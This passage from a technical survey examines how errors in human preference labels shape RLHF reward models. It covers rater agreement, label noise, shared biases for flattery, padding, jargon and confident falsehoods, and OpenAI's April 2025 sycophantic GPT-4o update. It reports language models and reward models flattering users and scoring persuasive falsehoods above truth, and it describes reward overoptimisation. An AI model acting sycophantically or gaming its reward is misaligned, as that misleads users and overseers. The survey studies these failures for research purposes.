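The formula gives the same A for p and 1 − p, so an agreement rate of 82% fits raters who are right 90% of the time as well as it fits raters who are wrong 90% of the time. Choosing the first reading means assuming that the raters are usually right, and no amount of agreement data can test that assumption.

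A dataset can mix the two cases. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on 800 comparisons, and flattery misleads them 90% of the time on another 200. Agreement is 82% in both parts, so the formula gives an overall rater accuracy of 90%, but the real figure is 74%. A model that learned every majority preference would have a label accuracy of 90% and a true accuracy of 80%, with all its errors in the 200 flattering cases. Those cases could be the densest region of the data, and the agreement rate would not distinguish them from the rest.

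Stiennon and colleagues describe a real case of this mismatch. In an earlier project, labellers had preferred summaries that copied heavily from the source, and the resulting model wrote summaries that the labellers rated highly but the researchers thought were fairly poor. For their own project, they trained the labellers, gave them regular feedback, and kept those who agreed with the researchers often enough. This helped bring the labellers' judgments closer to the researchers'. However, the 73% therefore partly reflects selection for agreement, and the labellers would adopt any mistaken preferences the researchers had.

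Raters are likely to make the same mistakes when they can't check an answer. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that a rater who doesn't understand a program's syntax may judge the program by its style, and that a rater comparing two long factual answers may miss the one false statement. If many raters missed that statement, they would all prefer the better-written answer.

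High agreement among AI judges needs particular caution because language models often share training data and methods, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The AI judges in *TaP* agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. If the judges' errors were independent, 90% agreement would imply 95% accuracy. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and the answers formed two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. That experiment tested what models write, not how they judge, but it shows that a second model may add little independent information. Agreement between people and AI judges in *TaP* reached 90% in the best case, which is some reassurance, although people and AI judges share several biases.

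### What happens when labels are flipped at random

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested how much label noise reward models can tolerate. They took four public preference datasets and swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a fixed share of pairs, picked at random. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. They report that performance held up until 30 to 40% of the labels had been flipped.

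"Held up" slightly overstates the result. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. If the peak had been 70%, keeping 79% of it would leave an accuracy of 55%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. But 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 90%.

This fits the theory, in which random errors shrink the score gap but don't reverse the ranking while they affect fewer than half the labels. Let q be the share of raters who prefer answer A, and e the share of labels flipped. The new share in favour of A is

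$$q'=(1-e)\,q+e\,(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q'-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\big(q-\tfrac12\big).$$

If 80% of raters prefer A and the experimenter flips 30% of the labels, 62% of the labels still favour A, and the fitted score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.49. Learning which response most raters prefer then takes about nine times as many labels as it would without flipping, for the same certainty. If 40% of the labels are flipped, it takes nearly forty times as many.

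Shen and colleagues saw the same effect in their models' predictions, which moved towards 50% as the noise increased. Calibration improved, with the expected calibration error for UltraFeedback falling from 18.3% to 8.6% when 30% of labels were flipped, presumably because the models had been overconfident. Stiennon and colleagues similarly found, with natural noise, that dropping the labellers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help their reward model, and that including low-confidence labels was better than leaving them out.

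None of this shows that reward models tolerate systematic rater bias. The flips were random, so a model could not learn to predict them from the answers, as it can with biased errors.

A dataset of 10,000 comparisons might have 3,000 wrong labels. If the errors are random, a model can still learn the correct ranking throughout, and it will then be right on every comparison while agreeing with only 70% of the labels. If the labels are instead wrong in exactly those comparisons where the worse answer is more flattering, a model that can recognise flattery will learn to reproduce the errors. It will then agree with all the labels but be right on only 70% of the comparisons.

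Shen and colleagues scored their models against the datasets' held-out labels and a public benchmark, so any bias that the original training labels share with those tests would count as correct.

### When neither rater is wrong

All of these calculations assume that one answer in each pair is better. Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where raters clearly diverged on 39% and 24% of the pairs. They examined samples of these pairs by hand and could assign more than one cause to each. Different tastes in length contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24%, respectively.

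Some prompts were unclear. One user told the model to pretend to be a database server. In one answer, the model introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. A rater could reasonably prefer either. For such a pair, 55% agreement measures how common each preference is, so converting it into rater accuracy would be meaningless.

Differences in background can also make two answers acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of Malaysia's independence, which can mean the independence of Malaya in 1957 or the formation of Malaysia in 1963. They recruited 20 Malaysians to judge three answers to each of 107 prompts. Three people judged each prompt, marking each answer as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority.

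Chua and colleagues see this as evidence that choosing a single winner discards valid answers. The 79% alone is weak support, because participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, at least two answers would have won a majority on about 80% of prompts. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, since they can show whether someone accepted an answer for a specific local or cultural reason.

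A more basic objection is that some raters may have no preference to report, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Such "non-attitudes" differ from preferences people construct on the spot, which depend on whatever the question brings to mind. They also differ from measurement problems, such as one rater taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean supportive.

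The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person scored the same exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement problems, and one as a real but unsettled preference. In one of the constructed-preference cases, a person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points once and 54 another time, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive. Because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

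Ratings in PluriHarms also changed with a prompt's wording. One rater gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls a harm score of 100, and gave a reworded version zero. Across pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Removing raters at random would also change some verdicts, but the less consistent raters tended to give lower harm scores, so chance is unlikely to explain all the changes.

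Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these effects need different treatments. A rating with no preference behind it should be dropped, while one that depends on context is still evidence about that context. This is their answer to the suggestion that a better statistical model of the raters could account for the effects, for example by giving each rater a separate reliability. They concede that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that nobody has yet established whether removing inconsistent ratings improves a reward model.

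Agreement rates depend partly on how raters choose when they have no preference. If they choose at random, they pull agreement towards 50% and add only noise. If they all pick the longer answer to get the task done, they raise agreement but bias the data towards longer answers.

### How reward models score contested answers

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model should give two answers nearly equal scores when raters are split between them, but Zhang and colleagues found that reward models often don't. They trained one model to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.34 points when raters strongly preferred opposite answers.

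This happens partly because developers often reduce several labels to a majority vote before training, so a 3–2 split and a 5–0 split become the same label. But the problem remained when Zhang and colleagues trained on every rater's label separately. A model also has to learn to predict from the text when people will disagree, and theirs evidently hadn't.

Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs, far more per item than usual. They measured how well the scores of six leading reward models tracked the average human rating. The correlation dropped substantially on the items where people disagreed most and on answers that people rated about equally good. Language models acting as judges showed the same pattern.

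Some of that drop would occur with any model. When answers have similar average ratings, there is little real variation to predict, and an average of 25 widely scattered ratings is less precise than an average of 25 similar ones. Still, the result is a warning about applying overall accuracy figures to contested questions. The result shows only how well models predict people's ratings, since a request for a metaphor has no correct answer.

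On such items, the majority label can easily change with the panel. If 60% of all possible raters prefer one answer, a panel of five will choose the other about 32% of the time. Close votes can be common on a subjective task. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026), five people rated each of 11,310 comments as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying, or as not bullying. For 15.5% of the comments, ratings tied for the most votes. Of the rest, 4.1% were unanimous and 28.6% split 3–2.

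The better classifiers that Bisharat and colleagues trained had about the same accuracy against those majority labels. One classifier scored 0.685 on a standard accuracy measure when trained on majority labels and 0.696 when trained on the full spread of votes. But the version trained on majority labels had nearly twice the error in predicting how the raters would split, at 0.294 against 0.155. Most of that difference came from overconfidence, which the researchers could reduce without retraining. These were classifiers, not reward models, but testing a reward model only against majority votes could miss the same fault.

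## In which common situations do raters err in the same direction?

Agreement among raters can't reveal a mistake that most of them share. To find one, researchers need comparisons where they know the better answer independently of the ratings, or where they can change only one feature of an answer. The bias they have studied most is a preference for answers that agree with the user.

### Agreeing with the user

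Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a weight $\alpha_i$ to each feature:

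$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23}\alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they don't differ. The fitted weights predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the strongest. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. An answer that matched the user's views and was otherwise equal might win 56% of the time instead of 50%. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances, so the two preferences favor different answers when the user is wrong.

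The regression doesn't show whether the raters made a mistake, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't a mistake. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets rated by people. A language model identified the user's claims, judged whether each was valid, and graded how far each answer agreed with it. They counted an answer as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

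| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Raters chose the inappropriate agreement, when only one answer had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 55% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 50% |

The last column is calculated from the rates Bhattacharjee and colleagues publish for each kind of pair. Pairs in which only one answer wrongly went along with the user made up 13% of the graded comparisons in Community Alignment, 15% in HH-RLHF and 20% in Chatbot Arena. At least a fifth of the sampled examples in each dataset contained a claim to grade.

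On these pairs, raters did no better than chance, and in two datasets they did slightly worse. The Chatbot Arena figure happens to match the 55% split in the earlier theoretical example, but it is an average, so raters may have been clearly right on some of these pairs and clearly wrong on others.

The figures are uncertain for two reasons. First, the answer that went along with the user may have been better in some other respect, so choosing it was not necessarily a mistake. Second, the grader makes errors. It matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items, but when two other language models regraded the same answers, they agreed with it on only 71% and 78% of the inappropriate-agreement flags. Random grading errors would pull the percentages towards 50, so the true lean could be larger than measured.

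Raters did much better when the user was right. If only one of the two answers wrongly challenged a valid claim, Chatbot Arena voters chose it 26% of the time and HH-RLHF raters 41%. Much of the general preference for agreement is therefore justified. But a reward model may learn to favor agreement from the many cases where the user is right, and then favor it where the user is wrong.

Requests for personal advice are harder to judge, because the facts often don't determine which answer is better. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 such requests in three preference datasets and found that the preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language than the rejected ones, which a reader might reasonably want. Of the behaviors compared, accepting the user's framing of the problem is the closest to an error, and the preferred answers were no more likely to do it.

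In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question how much preference data contributes to sycophancy. They tested three open model families after every stage of training. By the end of instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, each already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

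That result concerns the language models, which can be sycophantic before any reward model has scored them. It doesn't rule out sycophantic bias in the labels. In all three families, Yang and colleagues found that the chosen answers activated an internal "sycophancy direction" more strongly than the rejected ones, so a reward model trained on those pairs could still learn to favor sycophancy. Other models that had already gone through preference training also wrote many of the instruction-tuning examples.

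### How the raters' lean becomes a reward gap

The step from biased labels to a biased reward model can be made exact. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia take a prompt x in which the user holds a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that agree ($y_1$) and those that correct ($y_0$). They define the raters' bias on that prompt as the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one:

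$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right].$$

If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every such pair, B is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

They prove that if the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when B is positive. With unlimited data, the fitted model reproduces every choice probability, so the reward gap in each pair equals that pair's log-odds. The mean gap over all the mixed pairs is therefore B. More labels can't change its sign, because the proof already assumes infinitely many.

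B is not a count of wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat the corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it loses 99% of the time. Raters still choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs overall, but

$$B = 0.9\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}+0.1\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99}\approx -0.09,$$

so the average reward for agreement is lower than for correction. A few overwhelming defeats count for more than many narrow wins.

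Real choices never fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and a second theorem allows for that. Let ε be the average error in the fitted probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that both the true and the fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

$$\text{mean reward gap}\;\ge\; B(x)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

With δ = 0.1 and an average error of 2 points, the subtracted term is 0.22. A 60% lean would guarantee a fitted gap of at least 0.18, but a 55% lean, with a B of 0.20, would not guarantee a positive gap. The sign can flip, as in the paper's constructed set of four answers, where B is 0.32 but the fitted gap is −0.07.

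The effect of the gap depends on how often the language model agreed with the false belief before reinforcement learning. In the standard analysis of reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, a reward gap of g multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{\beta g}$ if all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another. Here β measures how strongly training favors higher reward over staying close to the original model. With β = 1 and a gap of 0.41, training would raise a 30% rate of agreement to 39%, but a 1% rate to only about 1.5%.

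Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human preferences. In some prompts, a user asked a factual question and tentatively suggested an answer. For example, one user asked whether muscle can turn into fat and added, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenged a previous answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to be accurate and correct any mistake. The reward models scored all 128 answers.

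The reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and favoured the corrections on the rest. The share of prompts where agreeing answers scored higher was slightly larger for challenges than for suggestions, and was similar for all three reward models.

The measured gap also predicted how the reward model's selections would change in best-of-N sampling. As N grew, the sampling returned more sycophantic answers on prompts where agreement scored higher and fewer on the rest.

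The prompts were built to contain a user's doubt or mistake, so the 30 to 40% isn't an error rate for ordinary use. It may also partly reflect style, because the instructions to be supportive probably produced warmer and less hedged answers, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. A few prompts had no correct answer, such as one in which the user asks the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The three reward models differ in design, but all are small compared with those that large developers use.

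### Length, formatting, jargon and vagueness

Almost any two answers differ in style, so a bias about style can affect nearly every comparison. To isolate this bias, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues built controlled pairs for *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to add one feature, such as padding or technical jargon, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so any other traces of GPT-4o's rewriting would tend to appear in both.

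Four reward models chose the padded answer in 60.1% of pairs, while the majority of three human judges chose it in 33.7%. The models chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and the human majority chose it in 20.9%. The models chose the answer with more structured formatting 89.5% of the time, and people did so about as often. Across all five features in the study, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

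If the reward models and the people had chosen jargon at those rates but independently of each other, they would have disagreed on about 49% of pairs. They disagreed on even more. So the reward models chose jargon more often than people did, and they also seem to have chosen it in different pairs.

The human majority is an unreliable standard for some of these features. The researchers count a 3–0 vote as 100% agreement and a 2–1 vote as two thirds, so three judges voting at random would average 75%. Agreement averaged 71.9% on padded answers and 74.1% on sycophantic ones. People had no strong shared preference about either, and some of the models' "errors" there are disagreements with a nearly random vote. Agreement was highest, at 85.7%, for vagueness, where three of the researchers judged the pairs themselves because the questions were technical.

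None of this shows which answer was more correct. Vagueness is the closest to a real fault, because a reader who asks a technical question and gets a list of broad statements learns little. A preference for bulleted lists is mostly a matter of taste, and tastes differ between groups of raters. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that Reddit users prefer informality and jokes, while the raters behind HH-RLHF and PRISM prefer answers without them. Wang and colleagues' style-controlled results on forum votes also fit the idea that much of the difference between groups of raters is in the presentation they prefer.

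To see where the models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one answer was formatted as a list, the label favoured that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Some of those labels may have been right, because in ordinary data the answer with technical terms may also come from the more knowledgeable writer. The controlled pairs remove that correlation, and the models still preferred jargon far more often than people did.

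To correct the reward models, the researchers supplied the missing contrast by taking training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and having GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature. In two cases, they mixed in some ordinary pairs. The table gives changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | How often the models chose it | Disagreement with the human majority |
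|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so the correction did not noticeably worsen performance elsewhere.

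The sycophancy result depends on the standard used to judge it. These reward models already chose the agreeable answer less often than people did, so a correction that made them choose it even less moved them further from the human rate. Bharadwaj and colleagues count that as overcorrection, but it might have been an improvement on questions where the user was wrong. Their test can't distinguish overcorrection from improvement because its prompts concerned matters of opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques.

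### Confident answers that are false

Raters give too little weight to factual errors, which are the clearest case of a mistake rather than a matter of taste. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that people's overall preference scores reflect many kinds of error but under-represent factual errors and inconsistency. When the researchers generated answers that varied in assertiveness, people preferred the more assertive ones, and assertiveness distorted their judgement of which answers contained errors.

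A rater can therefore go wrong by overlooking an error or by noticing it and choosing the answer anyway. Better tools help only with overlooked errors, but the gains from fact-checking tools in Liu and colleagues' project suggest that these are a large part of the problem.

Sharma and colleagues tested how often people recognize a persuasive falsehood. They used 266 misconceptions, about half of which came from either TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, or a podcast on bad health advice. In each prompt, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. Crowd workers chose between an answer that explained why the user was wrong and one that argued convincingly for the false belief. Five workers judged each pair without internet access. None of them had stated the belief, so they had no view to defend unless they happened to share it.

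Raters usually chose the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. A misconception counted as harder if Claude 2, a language model, gave the false claim a higher probability of being true. The reward model used to train Claude 2 also usually scored the truthful answer higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time.

When the truthful answer was a correction with no explanation, that reward model scored the false answer higher 95% of the time. It evidently rewarded a full, persuasive explanation more than a short true statement. Many human raters might do the same, though the crowd workers judged only truthful answers that gave reasons.

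The researchers chose these false answers by generating 4,096 for each misconception and keeping the one that a related reward model scored highest. The rates therefore describe the most persuasive falsehoods, not typical ones. They still matter because best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning similarly search for high-scoring answers.

In another test, the researchers drew 4,096 answers per misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic and used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge choosing from the same answers would have ended up with a sycophantic one only about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one.

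In other tests, where the answers came from a model without that instruction, selecting answers with the same reward model did reduce sycophancy. A truthful answer tends to score higher than an ordinary false one, but its advantage shrinks as the false answer becomes more persuasive.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

A change to ChatGPT in 2025 is the best-known case in which a developer linked plentiful user feedback to worse behaviour. The main source is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the event. On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous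 version, which took about a day.

The update added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said the signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The other changes included better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. But OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." It added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift.

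OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the sycophantic version of GPT‑4o. Standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI released the model because of the users' response. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

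Everything beyond that is inference. OpenAI didn't publish the number of ratings it used, but about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the available ratings were probably enormous in number and densest for the most ordinary conversations. If users tended to reward agreement there, collecting more of the same ratings would have strengthened the bias toward agreement. But OpenAI never isolated the ratings as the cause, and its account is equally consistent with a moderate bias that became harmful only when other changes removed a restraint on it.

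The user trial was also poorly suited to catching this problem. It measured, among other things, whether users liked the answers, and the new reward signal had trained the model to please them. A model can pass such a test because of the bias, much as a reward model can score well on held-out labels from its own raters. The expert testers were closer to an independent standard, though they gave impressions rather than a count of wrong answers.

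The case also shows that the situations that are common can change. OpenAI said people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. People especially welcome agreeable answers in such conversations, and raters can rarely check those answers.

### Are frequent situations more biased than rare ones?

Raters may know more about common subjects and so make fewer mistakes there. But many raters probably share the misconceptions that are common among users. Nobody seems to have tested directly how raters' accuracy differs between common and rare claims, by having the same raters judge both kinds after someone had checked which claims were true.

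The closest evidence comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who report how common each type of claim was and how far raters leaned towards agreement. The lean is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less. The table shows this lean for contested claims, which have real evidence or expert opinion on both sides. The percentages in brackets are the share of all graded examples that involved that type of content.

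| Content | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | +7.8 (86.4%) | +9.8 (91.7%) | +1.1 (59.4%) |
| Morals and relationships | +19.6 (18.1%) | +14.7 (12.6%) | +3.3 (30.2%) |
| The nature of AI | +12.1 (8.9%) | +11.1 (6.2%) | −3.2 (2.8%) |

In Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, raters were least biased on the most common type of content. In Community Alignment, they were most biased on the second most common type. Moral questions made up a larger share of Community Alignment than of the other two datasets, but raters' bias on them was smallest there. These figures don't support the idea that raters are more biased in common situations, and in two datasets they are evidence against it.

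This evidence is thin, however, because three broad types of content are a crude measure of frequency, and a lean on a contested claim isn't clearly an error. A lean is more plausibly an error on false claims about morals and relationships, where it was +23.4 in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. An average near zero can also result from sizeable leans in opposite directions. Among Community Alignment's American raters, the lean was about +10 on false factual claims and −14 on contested claims about the user's own character or abilities.

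The user's manner also seems to matter. When the user's claim was valid, Chatbot Arena voters leaned towards agreement by 21.8 points if the user sounded hostile to disagreement and by 13.4 if the user sounded open to it. When the claim was false and the user sounded open, they leaned towards correction by 3.5 points. The importance of the subject had no consistent effect. From low to high stakes, the lean rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

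Shapira and colleagues conjecture that another factor is raters' preference for answers that match their own beliefs. This bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. If that is right, reward models would do badly on popular misconceptions, because many users would state them and then reward answers that confirmed them, making the training data dense but wrongly labelled.

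The large lean in Chatbot Arena on false moral claims fits this, because voters there judge answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment's overall lean was close to zero even in its English comparisons, so language doesn't explain the contrast between the two datasets. But they also differ in their raters, their instructions and the models that wrote the answers. A cleaner test would show the same pairs of answers to the person who wrote the prompt and to someone who didn't, and check both sets of choices against the facts.

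## Can a measure of coverage warn that a score is wrong?

A reward model scores any text, including text unlike anything it was trained on. Researchers have therefore looked for a second number that developers can use to judge how far to trust the score. Most of their methods measure, directly or indirectly, how well the training data covers the answer. These methods can be good at catching unfamiliar answers, but they can't distinguish an error that most raters share from well-established knowledge.

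### Distance from the training answers

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, describe an early, cheap method. A reward model's last step multiplies its internal representation of the answer, a list of numbers e, by a list of weights. The researchers argue that the representation comes largely from pretraining and generalises well, while the weights depend entirely on the preference data. They therefore check whether the preference data contained answers with similar representations:

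$$U=b\,\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1}e},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i e_i e_i^\top.$$

The sum runs over every chosen and rejected answer in the training data, λ is a constant that keeps the matrix invertible, and b sets the scale. U is smaller when more training answers have representations that point the same way as e. U resembles the sparsity factor in Zhu and colleagues' theory. The proof that U bounds the error in the score, up to a constant, assumes an infinitely wide network.

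The method works with an existing reward model, and the developer inverts M only once. After that, the method needs about 17 million multiplications for each answer represented by 4,096 numbers, far fewer than the billions needed to produce the score.

To test the method, the researchers used a 13-billion-parameter reward model to label training data and judge quality. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on those labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller reward model. Eventually the smaller model's scores kept rising while the larger model's scores fell, and U rose as the scores diverged. Three 3-billion-parameter reward models, with about the same total size, gave a weaker warning, especially on summaries of Reddit posts, and using five didn't fix this.

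Subtracting the uncertainty from each score also improved training. On the Reddit task, judges preferred the resulting summaries in 50% of comparisons and those from ordinary training in 30%. A more elaborate version assumes the worst plausible weights for the answers as a whole, rather than for each answer separately. It won 75% of comparisons and lost 18%, but it also steered the model towards good reference summaries. When ordinary training used the same references, the elaborate version won 55% and lost 39%, so the references probably account for much of the larger gain.

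The formula can miss errors because it counts single answers, while a reward model learns from the differences between two answers. With thousands of Ukrainian pairs in the training data, U would be small for a new Ukrainian answer even if the model had the language bonus that Zhou and colleagues found.

### Disagreement among reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and see whether they agree. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten on the same data with the same settings. The ten gave widely varying scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. On a scale from 1 to 20, the typical variance in a preferred answer's score was between 3.8 and 5.1, depending on the type of question, or a standard deviation of about 2 points.

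Much of this variance is harmless because each model can have its own zero point. The gap between two answers' scores is a better guide. Its average variance was 2.37 on ordinary chat, 1.56 on safety, 0.80 on difficult chat and 0.09 on reasoning.

Less disagreement doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested an ensemble of five reward models on the same benchmark. The ensemble ranked 96% of the ordinary chat pairs correctly but only 50% of the difficult ones, which is no better than guessing. Yet Banerjee and colleagues' models disagreed less on the difficult pairs. The comparison is rough, since the two groups trained different models. Also, a standard deviation of 0.9 points can reverse a ranking if the typical gap between the two responses' scores is small, so the variance means little unless we know that gap.

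The main practical objection to ensembles is that the developer has to train every member, keep them all in memory and run each one on every answer. Sun and colleagues' five-member ensemble used five times the computation of a single ordinary reward model, and averaged 84.8% on the benchmark against the single model's 82.9%.

### A range in place of a number

Sun and colleagues' own method gets an uncertainty estimate from a single model. Their reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and its predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over both distributions:

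$$P(A\succ B)=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_{\text{logistic}}(z)\big],\qquad z\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2\big).$$

A model can learn the ranges from ordinary preference pairs alone. If the mean gap is 2 in favour of the rater's choice, a standard deviation of 2 in z lowers the predicted chance of that choice from 88% to about 77%. If the gap is 2 the other way, the same spread raises it from 12% to about 23%. Training pushes this predicted chance up, so it narrows the ranges where the model agrees with the labels and widens them where it doesn't.

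The researchers then define an answer's uncertainty u as the average overlap between its range and those of many other answers. Two ranges that each have a standard deviation of 1 have an overlap of 1, meaning complete overlap, if their means are equal, and 0.14 if their means are 4 apart.

They compared this model's uncertainty on familiar chat questions with its uncertainty on five datasets of mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese. The model's uncertainty was clearly higher on the five unfamiliar datasets, while the ensemble's was similar on all the data. The model's accuracy, 84.2%, was close to the ensemble's. The researchers then trained a small language model on the score minus a penalty of 10u. Its win rate against GPT-4o, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, peaked at 54.7% after 960 steps and then declined. With an ordinary reward model, the decline began earlier, after a peak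 of 49.1% at 640 steps.

Under this definition of uncertainty, an answer that scores far above the others counts as fairly certain unless its range is wide, because it overlaps little with them. In the example of two ranges, an answer 4 points above the rest would lose 1.4 points to the penalty, while a typical answer would lose 10. Optimisation selects for unusually high scores, and some of them are errors. Still, using σ alone as the penalty worked less well in the experiments.

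### Intervals checked on held-out ratings

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a check against data the reward model hasn't trained on. The model learns from numerical ratings instead of comparisons. For each answer, it estimates cut points that divide the possible ratings into ranges, each of which should contain the real rating equally often.

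The researchers then use a held-out set of rated answers. For each answer, they find the narrowest single slice, then the narrowest block of two neighbouring slices, and so on, until the block contains the actual rating. Suppose nine slices are enough for 90% of the held-out answers. The interval for each new answer is then its own narrowest block of nine neighbouring slices, and a wide interval means the score is unreliable. This is a form of conformal prediction, a technique for setting the width of intervals from past errors.

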